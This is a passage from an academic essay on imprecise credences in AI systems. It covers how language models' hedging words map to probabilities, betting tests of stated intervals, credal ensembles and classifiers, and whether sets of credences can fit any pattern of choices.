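Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what number each of eleven expressions stands for, ten times per expression. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and mostly gave similar numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

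In principle, the numbers given for "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100, since an event is likely when its opposite is unlikely. They added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people. The shortfall probably reflects how the words are understood, because nobody was asked about a particular event, though such numbers could be coherent as lower probabilities, like the probe's readings for R and not-R.

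Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and four small models did worse. For the stronger models, then, a hedged phrase preserves most of the information in the original number.

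Models may not use the words that way in their own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of the values people give to 115 expressions and prompted models to include such expressions in their answers. They then used optimization to find the value for each expression that best predicted whether the answer was correct. The results below are for GPT-4o on science questions.

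| Expression | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The fitted values are a poor guide to what the words mean when the model uses them. They run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and three expressions share the value 0.355. It is implausible that every answer GPT-4o called "likely" was wrong, so the values are better treated as a rough ordering than as accuracy rates. The ordering is still informative, because it puts "very likely" well below "I think".

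Hedges track accuracy to some extent. Using only the human values, Duan and colleagues predicted which answers were correct better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the human values scored 0.41, worse than guessing, and the fitted values scored about 0.6. The fitted values also transferred fairly well between models on the science questions, with scores from 0.60 to 0.72.

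Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's hedges consistently reflect its own confidence, rather than its accuracy. For every sentence containing a hedge, they sampled more responses to the same question and measured the fraction that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these fractions to give each hedge a confidence level for each of 13 models on each of 11 datasets. GPT-5's averages predicted its consistency on new questions from the same dataset with a mean error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on other datasets. The averages for different hedges were also close together.

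The order of the hedges seemed more stable across datasets, largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. Without that option, the correlation between the rankings on different datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models apparently distinguish hedging from not hedging much more reliably than they distinguish "likely" from "probably". The method also measures confidence by consistency, and Keeling and Street raise doubts about equating the two.

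### A vague word for an exact credence

A model with an exact credence of 0.72 may say "likely" because that is the normal word for it. A reader who consults NATO's scale learns only that the credence is between 0.60 and 0.90, and that range describes the reader's ignorance. Developers can build in this loss of information. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) sorts a model's numerical confidence into bins and assigns each bin a hedge taken from studies of human usage. If a model learned its hedges this way, converting "likely" back into an interval would give the edges of a bin.

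Conversely, a model with a representor from 0.55 to 0.85 could round it off and say "70%". "Probably not" is compatible with both an exact credence of 0.3 and a representor from 0.1 to 0.4.

An interpreter can distinguish a vague word from an imprecise credence by collecting many propositions that a model calls "likely" and offering it tickets on each at a range of prices. If the model switches from buying to selling at one sharp price for each proposition, but that price is 0.62 for some and 0.85 for others, its credences are exact and it uses "likely" for a wide range of them. If it instead refuses to buy or sell at any price from 0.60 to 0.80 on each proposition, its credences are imprecise, provided the usual controls rule out loss aversion and a reluctance to trade.

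### Testing stated bounds against prices

The same offers can test numerical intervals that a model states. Yang and colleagues compared a model's stated intervals with the answers it picked, but did not offer it bets at fixed prices. Suppose the model reports 0.40 to 0.60 for R, the proposition that the next patient will recover, and the interpreter then offers the R ticket in separate conversations. The table shows what the model should do if the interval is the range of its representor, if it is a confidence interval around a recovery rate and the model's credence in R is exactly 0.50, or if the model has an exact credence that varies evenly between 0.40 and 0.60 from one conversation to the next. The first column of predictions assumes that the model follows gamma-maximin or Bewley's inertia.

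| Price of the R ticket | Representor | Confidence interval | Spread across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.35 | buys | buys | buys |
| $0.45 | declines | buys | buys 75% of the time, sells 25% |
| $0.55 | declines | sells | buys 25% of the time, sells 75% |
| $0.65 | sells | sells | sells |

Only prices inside the stated interval distinguish the three readings. An experiment that offered the ticket only at $0.35 and $0.65 would confirm the stated bounds under all three readings.

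The midpoint is a serious alternative to the bounds, because Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability is a relatively good measurement of the degree of belief that predicts a capable model's decisions. They also tried modeling each case with two hidden numbers instead of one, which did not detectably improve their predictions. A second number should have helped if models had representors of varying width, but the study's yes-or-no decision prompts would have hidden most of the effect of that width.

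They also found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, so the interpreter should allow the same amount of reasoning before asking for bounds and before offering prices. The interpreter should also do the two in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, so that the stated interval can't influence the trades.

A match on one proposition could be luck, so the interpreter should also change the evidence the model has. If the model learns that 500 of 1,000 patients recovered, a 95% confidence interval shrinks to about 0.47 to 0.53. A model that reports this narrower interval but still declines bets at $0.45 and $0.55 is not betting according to the bounds it reports.

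## Ensembles and credal classifiers as built-in sets of credences

An interpreter who has only a model's bets and stated intervals must guess whether several probability functions underlie them. Some AI systems are built with several, so the interpreter can inspect each one, but must still determine whether the system uses them as a set when it acts or merges them into one function beforehand.

### Three networks and one answer

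A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ somewhat.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Network 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Network 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.483 | 0.383 | 0.133 |
| Lowest | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Highest | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

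A standard deep ensemble averages the three functions and answers A. A system that kept them as a set could rule out C, because A's lowest probability (0.35) is above C's highest (0.20). It could not rule out B, because Network 3 gives B the highest probability. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all permit both A and B, while gamma-maximin picks A.

Averaging also requires weights, and equal weights are only a convention. If Network 3 had more than two thirds of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, averaging would select B.

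A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that engineers often run such a network with weights sampled from this distribution. The prediction is the average of the results. Although the samples resemble an ensemble, the network's credal state is a single distribution over weights, and the probability calculus requires averaging over it. The lowest and highest probabilities among the samples therefore aren't the bounds of a representor. The gap between them would tend to grow with more samples, as it would with a model's repeated answers.

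Engineers can still build a set from either kind of system. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) takes the lowest and highest probability of each answer across the networks or samples, and forms the set of all probability functions within these bounds. The version in *probly* (2026) reuses ten networks from an existing deep ensemble with no further training. The same ten networks can therefore produce an averaged prediction or a credal set, depending only on how the code combines their outputs.

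The credal wrapper then reduces the set to a single distribution, the intersection probability, to choose an answer. This distribution moves each answer's probability the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper bound, with the fraction chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the lower bounds add up to 0.75 and the upper bounds to 1.25, so the fraction is one half and the result is (0.475, 0.375, 0.15). The wrapper therefore answers A, as the plain average does. It otherwise uses the set only to measure uncertainty, as the gap between the highest and lowest entropy of the set's members. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trains a single network to imitate such an ensemble, and it too answers from a single distribution and uses the set to measure uncertainty.

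Building the set from bounds loses information here too, as it did for the credences the interpreter inferred from three ticket choices. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that the set built from bounds contains all the weighted averages of the networks and may contain more. The function (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) fits all the bounds in the example but isn't a weighted average, because only Network 3 gives C as much as 0.2.

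A set of Bayesian networks is a better candidate for a credal state, because its members can disagree about the distribution over weights. But the implementation in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) draws only one sample from each network and takes all the weighted averages of the samples, so part of the spread comes from random sampling.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

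Credal classifiers start from a set of probability functions and update each one on the data. The best-known credal classifier uses Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model.

A Bayesian who wants to learn a success rate needs a prior, a distribution over the possible rates before the first trial. A common choice is a Dirichlet prior, which has a strength *s* and gives success an initial probability *t*. After *n* successes in *N* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

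(*n* + *st*) / (*N* + *s*).

The strength works like a number of imaginary earlier trials, of which a share *t* succeeded. Walley's model fixes *s* but lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1, which gives

lower probability = *n* / (*N* + *s*), upper probability = (*n* + *s*) / (*N* + *s*).

With a strength of 2, seven successes in ten trials give bounds of 7/12 and 9/12, or about 0.58 and 0.75. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials without assuming how they turned out.

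| Data (strength 2) | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| no trials | 0 | 1 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| 70 successes in 100 | 0.686 | 0.706 |

The width of the range is *s*/(*N* + *s*), so it depends on the amount of evidence and the designer's choice of *s*, not on what the evidence shows. With *s* = 1, seven successes in ten trials give a range of 0.64 to 0.73.

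*Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon 2001) uses the model in a classifier. Its precise counterpart, naive Bayes, calculates the probability of each class from how common the class is and how often each feature of the case occurs within it, treating the features as independent within a class. The naive credal classifier does this under every prior in its set. Following the maximality rule, it drops a class only if one particular other class is more likely under every resulting probability function, and it returns all the classes that remain.

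The simplest case has two classes and no features. With a strength of 2, the classifier returns a single class only if that class leads by more than two cases, as it does after a split of seven to three. After a split of five to four, the leading class has a probability between 5/11 and 7/11, so the classifier returns both classes. A classifier with a single Dirichlet prior, with *t* = 1/2, would give the leading class a probability of 6/11 and return only that class. SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probabilities, calls such classifications prior-dependent in its teaching slides, because the most probable class changes with the prior, which a classifier with only one prior cannot detect.

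Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, extended the method to missing data. If nobody knows why a value is missing, the classifier takes into account every value it could have had. They compared it with naive Bayes on a range of public data sets. On every one, naive Bayes was much less accurate on the cases where the credal classifier returned several classes than on those where it returned one. The cases where it returned several classes were therefore ones where the data really were a poor guide. The credal classifier was sometimes too cautious, especially with missing data, because it allows for the worst possible explanation of why a value is missing.

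Corani and Zaffalon call the returned classes incomparable, except in the rare case of an exact tie. The classifier is as close as any working system comes to Levi's black box with several probability functions in it. All the functions are permissible, each changes by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and the classifier's output depends on the whole set. Its choices are limited, though, because it can list classes but can't bet on them.

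### Five adapters on one language model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built a credal set into language models. For each task, they left the weights of an existing model unchanged and trained five adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter its answers. The adapters differ by design in size, learning rate, random starting point, training examples and which parts of the network they modify. The five resulting probability functions are the members of the credal set.

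They object to averaging because it hides disagreement. Two adapters that give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two that both give it 0.5. Their system uses interval dominance. It returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability across the adapters is higher than the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns every answer that no other answer beats in this way. If the adapters agree exactly, the rule reduces to picking the most likely answer.

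For multiple-choice questions, the system applies this rule to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. For open questions, the first token can be misleading. One question was what families make for the festival of Diwali, and the correct answer was "special holiday meals". The probability of beginning with "special" ranged from 0.029 to 0.938 across the adapters, mostly because some were more likely to capitalize the word. An interpreter would be badly wrong to treat that range as an imprecise credence about festival food.

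Manchingal and colleagues avoid the problem with a method they call credal decoding. The system extends several partial answers at once. It drops a partial answer if the highest probability any adapter gives it is below the lowest probability any adapter gives some completed answer. At each step it keeps at most eight of the rest, ranked by their highest probability under any adapter. The adapters then judge which completed answers mean the same thing, and the system groups answers only if all five adapters agree. Each adapter's probability for a meaning is the sum of its probabilities for the answers in that group. The method adds the probability of answers the system never wrote out to the upper bound of every meaning, so a limited search makes the system more cautious.

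In the Diwali case, the system completed nine answers, which all meant the same thing. The adapters assigned that meaning a probability between 0.776 and 0.872, and assigned at most 0.224 to answers the system had not completed. No other meaning could therefore be more probable, so the system committed to that answer.

The table shows the share of questions on which the system committed, with its accuracy on those questions in brackets. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests, CoQA has conversational questions about a passage, and TriviaQA has trivia questions with or without a passage to consult.

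| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 86% (98%) | 83% (97%) | 91% (95%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 88% (93%) | 73% (91%) | 89% (92%) |
| CoQA | 48% (96%) | 40% (95%) | 31% (91%) |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 46% (96%) | 32% (96%) | 24% (95%) |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 1% (100%) | 1% (100%) | 6% (94%) |

The system is right far more often when it commits. On TriviaQA without a passage, Qwen's best answer is correct on 56% of all questions and on 95% of those where it commits. The perfect scores in the bottom row are weak evidence, because each is based on three questions out of 250.

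When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passages in CoQA with irrelevant ones, commitment fell to between 4% and 8%, and most of the few answers the system still committed to were wrong. Corrupting the supporting fact in the multiple-choice tests reduced commitment much less, from around 90% to between 65% and 71%.

To find out what the set adds, they averaged the probabilities from the same five adapters and ranked questions by how spread out the averages were. Each method then answered the 80% of questions for which its uncertainty was lowest. The next table shows how many percentage points more accurate the credal system was.

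| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | +0.3 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.3 | +8.0 | −0.2 |
| CoQA | +0.5 | +0.5 | +8.2 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | +1.0 | +1.5 | −4.0 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | −0.5 | −2.0 | −4.5 |

Most of these differences are small, and on the last three tasks a half-point difference amounts to one question. Manchingal and colleagues also found that when the averaged ensemble lists as many answers as the credal system, the two lists contain the correct answer equally often. They conclude that the ensemble determines which answers are in the set and the rule determines how many.

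The system always commits to an answer whose probability is above one half under every adapter, because no alternative can then reach one half under any of them. In the 2,250 open-question cases checked, it committed without such a majority only nine times. An observer who saw only when the system commits could hardly distinguish it from a system with a single probability for each answer and a cutoff of 0.5.

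In a further experiment, the system with Gemma committed on 97% of 250 harmful requests, and its committed answers were refusals. Safety training had taught every adapter to begin these answers in the same way. On harmless requests, the system committed 38% of the time. A refusal from such a system can therefore reflect agreement among all its members, whereas a set of credences was supposed to explain refusals by disagreement among its members.

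### Sets inside a single network

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) describes a model that has no separate ensemble members and assigns probability to groups of tokens as well as to single ones. In their example, the model completes "Joe likes to play" with "baseball" or "basketball". It may give each word a probability of 0.5, which they take to mean that either continuation is fine. It may instead give a probability of 1 to the pair and 0 to each word alone, which means that one of the two is right but the model can't determine which. Each word then has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

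The model chooses its next token in the same way in both cases, although their credal sets differ. It divides each group's probability equally among the group's tokens, which gives each word 0.5, and picks from the result. The width of the credal set is used only to estimate the model's uncertainty, for instance to flag answers it may have invented.

Each network in Wang and colleagues' credal deep ensembles produces a lower and an upper probability for every answer. Training fits the upper probabilities to all the examples in a batch but the lower ones only to the hardest examples, on the assumption that future cases may resemble these. Wang and colleagues found that the bounds collapse into single values if both are fitted to all the examples. The width of the interval therefore depends on a setting that the engineers choose.

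The ensemble averages its networks' lower bounds and upper bounds separately. Unlike the random-set model, it then uses the bounds themselves to choose, picking the answer with either the highest lower bound or the highest upper bound. In image recognition tests, it was more accurate than standard deep ensembles and better at recognizing when an image was unfamiliar. But it always gives one answer, and any one of these choices could have come from a single probability function.

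### When the set is the system's representor

The ensemble of three shows how different designs can look alike from outside. Suppose each design also traded $1 tickets on A.

| Use of the three networks | Answer | Sure to buy up to | Sure to sell from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | A | $0.483 | $0.483 |
| Intersection probability | A | $0.475 | $0.475 |
| Gamma-maximin | A | $0.35 | $0.60 |
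| Interval dominance | A or B | $0.35 | $0.60 |

A bet's expected value under the averaged probabilities is the average of its expected values under the three networks. A system that averages therefore ranks every pair of bets, and a small improvement breaks any tie. It chooses exactly like an agent with one precise credence function, so an interpreter who assigned it a representor from 0.35 to 0.60 would wrongly predict that it might refuse to trade at $0.40.

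With an ensemble, researchers can test this by changing the members while keeping the average fixed. Suppose they move 0.1 of probability from B to A in Network 1, and 0.1 from A to B in Network 3. The average is unchanged, so a system that averages the members makes the same choices as before. Under gamma-maximin, the highest buying price falls from $0.35 to $0.25 and the lowest selling price rises from $0.60 to $0.70. The set is the system's representor only if some of the system's choices change in this way. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use similarly requires that a model rely on a representation in producing its output.

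A stored set might still represent uncertainty even if the system averages it away, because its members can affect later choices. Suppose an ensemble contains two language models, and E is a possible piece of evidence. One model gives E a probability of 0.8, and gives R a probability of 0.9 if E is true. The other gives 0.2 and 0.1. On average, E has a probability of 0.5, and E and R together have 0.37, so the averaged function implies that R has a probability of 0.74 once E is known. But if E turns out to be true and the ensemble again averages its models equally, it gives R only 0.5. An ensemble of two identical models with the same averages beforehand would give 0.74.

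The members therefore affect how the ensemble learns. But at each moment it still acts on one exact credence function, so the members explain changes in its credences rather than gaps in its preferences. A full Bayesian average would shift weight toward the model that predicted E and arrive at 0.74, so the 0.5 is a failure of coherence, not a sign of imprecision.

The reply is stronger when something acts on the stored set. For example, disagreement among an ensemble's networks, or the width of a random-set model's credal set, can trigger a warning or block an answer. If the interpreter counts that safeguard as part of the system, some of the system's choices depend on the set, but usually only on one number calculated from it, such as its width. If only an engineer uses the number, to learn about the system, an interpretationist who counts all the physical facts may still mention the set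 when describing how the system works, but has no reason to count it among the system's credences.

Even a set that guides choices may look arbitrary, because its designer chose the members. Manchingal and colleagues defend their choice by saying that the training data don't settle which of these ways of fitting the model is right. But they tried only five of many possible ways, and adding an adapter can widen the range of probabilities for an answer but never narrow it. With the same underlying Llama model and the same CoQA questions, the share of questions on which Llama committed to its first token fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five. The study also didn't separate the effect of varying the adapters' design from that of varying their training examples.

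Adapters can also agree too much, since all five share one underlying model and, as Manchingal and colleagues warn, may share its mistakes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports a finding by Kirsch that shared weights can make nominally independent ensemble members behave like far fewer models. The multiple-choice results show some sign of this. The observed accuracy fell inside the system's intervals in 24 of 30 groups of questions and below the lower bound in the other six.

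None of this prevents the set from being the system's representor. People's credences also depend on upbringing and chance, and an interpreter describes the credences they have, whether or not they should have them. But it limits what we can learn from the set's width. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the range narrows by a known formula as evidence accumulates, so a wide range means little evidence. In an ensemble of adapters, a wide range may come from little evidence, a varied choice of adapters or a large number of them.

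## Whether a set of credences can fit any behavior and what it explains

An interpreter can keep adding probability functions to a representor until it fits whatever the system did. At the extreme, the representor gives R every probability from 0 to 1, and maximality then permits the system to buy, sell or decline the R ticket at any price between $0 and $1. If the interpreter can always fall back on this set, calling a system's credences imprecise doesn't help us predict what the system will do. We can judge how far this worry is justified by counting the patterns of choice that each hypothesis rules out.

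### Counting patterns at nine prices

Suppose an interpreter offers the R ticket at nine prices, from $0.10 to $0.90 in steps of $0.10, and the system buys, declines or sells at each. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible patterns of choices.

If a system's exact credence equals none of the nine prices, it falls below all of them, above all of them, or in one of the eight gaps between them. With linear utility, that position determines every purchase and sale, so only 10 patterns are possible.

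A system that follows the unanimity rule with Bewley's inertia buys at prices below its lower probability, sells at prices above its upper probability and declines in between. The numbers of purchases and sales determine the pattern, and they add up to at most nine. That leaves 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 patterns, 10 of which are the patterns for exact credences. Nine others contain a single refusal, which an exact credence equal to the refused price would also allow. So a representor accounts for 36 patterns that no exact credence does, and rules out more than 99% of all possible patterns. Gamma-maximin gives the same 55.

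The result is very different if the system must buy or sell at each price. There are then 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, of which exact credences still allow 10. If the system may pick either side whenever the members of its representor disagree, the number of patterns that imprecise credences allow depends on how many of the nine prices the range of probabilities may contain.

| Most prices the range may contain | Patterns allowed | Share of all 512 |
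|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2% |
| 3 | 32 | 6% |
| 5 | 96 | 19% |
| 7 | 256 | 50% |
| 9 | 512 | 100% |

A set of credences can therefore fit any behavior when choices are forced and the set's width is unlimited. Allowing the system to decline prevents this only if the decision rule also determines when it declines. Maximality merely permits declining, so under that rule the widest set allows all 19,683 patterns.

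Even the widest set of credences rules out some choices that these offers don't test. Suppose a system can buy either a ticket on R for $0.40 or a ticket on "R and Q" for $0.50, and each pays $1. The first ticket is cheaper and pays whenever the second does, so it has a higher expected value under every probability function. A system that buys the second ticket violates all four decision rules, whatever its representor.

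### Choices that no representor allows

A cycle of strict preferences leaves the identified set empty, so no set of credences, however wide, can fit it. But it is hard to show that the preferences are strict, because a system that must choose may pick A over B, B over C and C over A without preferring any of them. The interpreter can add a cent to the option the system passed over in each pair and repeat each offer many times. If the system still makes all three picks every time, a set of credences is a poor explanation of the cycle.

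A system that buys a ticket on a single proposition at one price and declines it at a lower price isn't following the unanimity rule with inertia. Under that rule, if a system buys the R ticket at $0.50, its lowest probability for R must be at least 0.50, so it expects to gain at least $0.10 by buying at $0.40. Maximality permits both choices if the system's range of probabilities for R includes both prices. But it doesn't explain why a system would buy at $0.50 and decline at $0.40 in all of a hundred conversations.

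An interpreter might also protect the hypothesis by assigning a new representor for each prompt. Suppose the system buys at $0.60 when the prompt calls the offer an investment, and sells at $0.50 when the prompt calls it a bet. No single set allows both choices under inertia, because the first requires a lower probability of at least 0.60 and the second an upper probability of at most 0.50. Over two wordings and nine prices, one stable representor allows only 55 patterns of choices, while a separate representor for each wording allows 55 × 55 = 3,025.

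Even exact credences can fit any behavior if the interpreter may reassign them freely. An interpreter who can assign a new credence for every prompt can choose one near 1 wherever the system buys, one near 0 wherever it sells, and one equal to the price wherever it declines. That fits all 19,683 patterns. Attributing a credal state therefore requires saying when the state changes, for instance only when the system receives evidence. Moon's small models would violate that condition, because adding one line of formatting raised their abstention rate from 20% to 91% of questions.

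### How many orderings fit any choices

Economists have studied a similar problem for choices from menus. Suppose an interpreter knows which option an agent picks from every menu that can be made from N options. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask how many orderings of the options are needed for each pick to be the best available option under at least one ordering. N orderings are enough, because each option can be at the top of one.

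They prove that N − 1 orderings are always enough. Take any option *b* that the agent doesn't pick from the full menu, and for every other option write an ordering with that option first and *b* second. If the agent picks something other than *b* from a menu, the ordering headed by that option explains the pick. If the agent picks *b*, the menu must lack some option *x*, and *b* is the best available option in the ordering headed by *x*.

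With four options, there are eleven menus of two or more options and 20,736 ways of choosing one option from each menu. Only 24 of these choice patterns fit a single ordering, but every one fits some set of three orderings. More generally, N − 1 orderings are enough for N options, and as N grows, the share of patterns that fewer orderings can explain tends to zero.

The result carries over to representors. If the options are tickets on N different states, exactly one of which will occur, every ordering of the tickets matches some probability function. E-admissibility lets the agent choose any option that some member of the representor ranks top among those available. For any pattern of picks, there is therefore a representor with N − 1 members that permits it.

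Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler hold that the more orderings an explanation needs to fit an agent's choices, the less it means. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies a different class of models, in which an agent combines several utility functions. It shows that, under one further assumption, an interpreter generically needs at most five functions for each "mistake" in the agent's choices.

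The number of orderings is only a rough guide, as Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler acknowledge. One of their examples, from Luce and Raiffa, is a diner who picks chicken over steak but chooses steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. Two orderings explain this well, because a simple rule determines which one applies. Another diner always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Fitting these choices takes three orderings when there are eight slices, but the natural explanation is a single wish to have cake without looking greedy.

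The comparison suggests that a good explanation by a representor would need to specify which member's ranking governs a particular pick. E-admissibility doesn't determine this, so it leaves out the part that makes the first diner's two orderings convincing. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models go further, because they at least estimate how often each ordering governs a choice.

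### Giving credit for what a hypothesis rules out

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success that penalizes permissive theories. It is the share of observed cases that fit the theory minus the share of all possible cases that the theory allows. A theory that allows everything scores zero, since both shares are 1.

Suppose an interpreter collects forced choices at the nine prices for each of 100 propositions, with the following invented results.

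| Hypothesis | Records that fit | Share of patterns allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credences | 60% | 2% | 0.58 |
| Ranges containing at most three prices | 75% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Ranges of any width | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Here the extra flexibility is justified for the moderate ranges but not the unlimited ones. If the system may decline and follows inertia, even ranges of any width lose only 0.003, because they allow only 55 of 19,683 patterns.

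Selten's measure counts all patterns equally, so it gives a hypothesis too much credit for excluding patterns that hardly any system would produce, such as buying only at odd multiples of $0.10. A system that declines every offer because of a trained policy also counts as a success for the widest representor. The interpreter therefore needs to compare the hypothesis with its serious rivals as well as with random patterns.

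### When the decision rule is also unknown

The count of 55 patterns assumed a decision rule and linear utility. An interpreter who may choose both has far more freedom to fit behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyze this freedom in interpreting a person's goals. They describe the person with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward function into actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function. So even knowing everything someone does in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

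A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They describe three degenerate explanations that fit any behavior:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the behavior.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

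A short program can construct each of these three explanations from the behavior itself, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also produces an explanation that is about as simple but gives the person the opposite goals.

The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this qualitatively and present it as a conjecture. The formal results also depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, although they hold for any language in which a few basic operations are short.

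For an interpreter of bets, the representor and utilities correspond to the reward function, and the decision rule corresponds to the planner. The price record fits both a representor with inertia and an exact credence with loss aversion. It also fits any credences if the decision rule is "buy up to $0.30, sell from $0.60, and otherwise decline". That last explanation may well be the shortest. If all these explanations were equally good, Hájek and Smithson's argument would leave the system's credences almost wholly indeterminate.

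Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or roughly rational behavior, and that observation alone can't supply them. They think people share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. An interpretationist can easily accept this conclusion, because interpretationism already relies on a standard of rationality.

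An interpreter who picks the decision rule after seeing the choices can make any representor fit them. It is safer to estimate the rule from tickets whose probabilities the prompt states, and then keep it fixed for the R ticket. This also requires assuming that the system treats R as it treats a known chance in every respect except its credence, but the interpreter has at least stated that assumption in advance.

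### Why a maximally wide set cannot learn

Widening a representor has a drawback when the system receives evidence. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) criticizes the view that someone with no evidence about a proposition should have credences covering the whole range from 0 to 1. She assumes the standard reading of a representor, on which an agent is definitely more confident of one proposition than another only if every member gives the first a higher probability.

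In one of her arguments, one urn contains only green marbles and a second contains marbles of unknown colors. A rational agent should be more confident of drawing green from the first, so every member of the agent's set must give green from the second urn a probability below 1. Removing only the endpoints 0 and 1 from the range doesn't solve the problem, because a third urn might hold a million marbles, all green except one. The agent should be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the second, so no member can give green from the second urn a probability as high as 0.999999.

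Her other argument is more important for interpreting behavior. An urn contains either only green marbles or exactly one tenth green marbles. Let *p* be a member's probability that all the marbles are green. After a green marble is drawn and put back, Bayes' rule changes this to

*p* / (0.1 + 0.9*p*).

Each green draw multiplies the odds by 10. This raises every credence in the set that is strictly between 0 and 1, but a credence of 0 stays at 0. However many green draws there are, some credence in the set also starts close enough to 0 to remain near it.

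| Range before any draws | After one green marble | After three green marbles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.99 | 0.991 to 0.9999 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.01 to 0.9999 | 0.50 to 0.999999 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Rinard points out that the bottom row would stay the same after four billion green marbles, and that leaving out 0 and 1 themselves makes no difference. The middle row shows that a very wide range can change with evidence, though more slowly than a narrower one.

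A range of 0 to 1 for a single event doesn't always prevent learning. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model starts with that range for the next trial but narrows it after each one, because fixing the strength *s* limits how slowly each prior can respond to evidence. Learning fails in Rinard's urn because the set contains credences that no amount of evidence will bring closer together.

A system that has the widest representor and follows inertia would decline every ticket on the all-green hypothesis, however many green marbles it saw. If it starts buying, the interpreter should give it a narrower representor. But if the system is forced to choose and picks arbitrarily when its credences don't settle the choice, buying doesn't rule out the widest representor. That representor permits the system to switch from selling to buying as green marbles accumulate, but it also permits the reverse, so it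 can't explain why the choices followed the evidence.

Rinard suggests a weaker reading of intervals, on which a range of 0.30 to 0.60 means only that every number outside it is definitely not the agent's credence. The numbers inside may be indeterminate, or one of them may be the agent's exact credence. Several ranges can therefore be accurate for the same agent, and narrower ones are more specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related distinction from Walley, between a set that captures all of an agent's dispositions to bet and one that captures only some, and says he regards most models as the incomplete kind. An interpreter who uses the weak reading does not claim that the system's credences are imprecise, so a wide range means only that the evidence rules out few values.

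### Whether a representor explains choices or restates them

A representor could exclude most patterns of choice, be updated normally and still be only a compact summary of the choices. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) raise this objection to the classical theorems in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. Similarly, a theorem shows that an agent with suitable preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but not that the resulting probability and utility functions describe the agent's state of mind.

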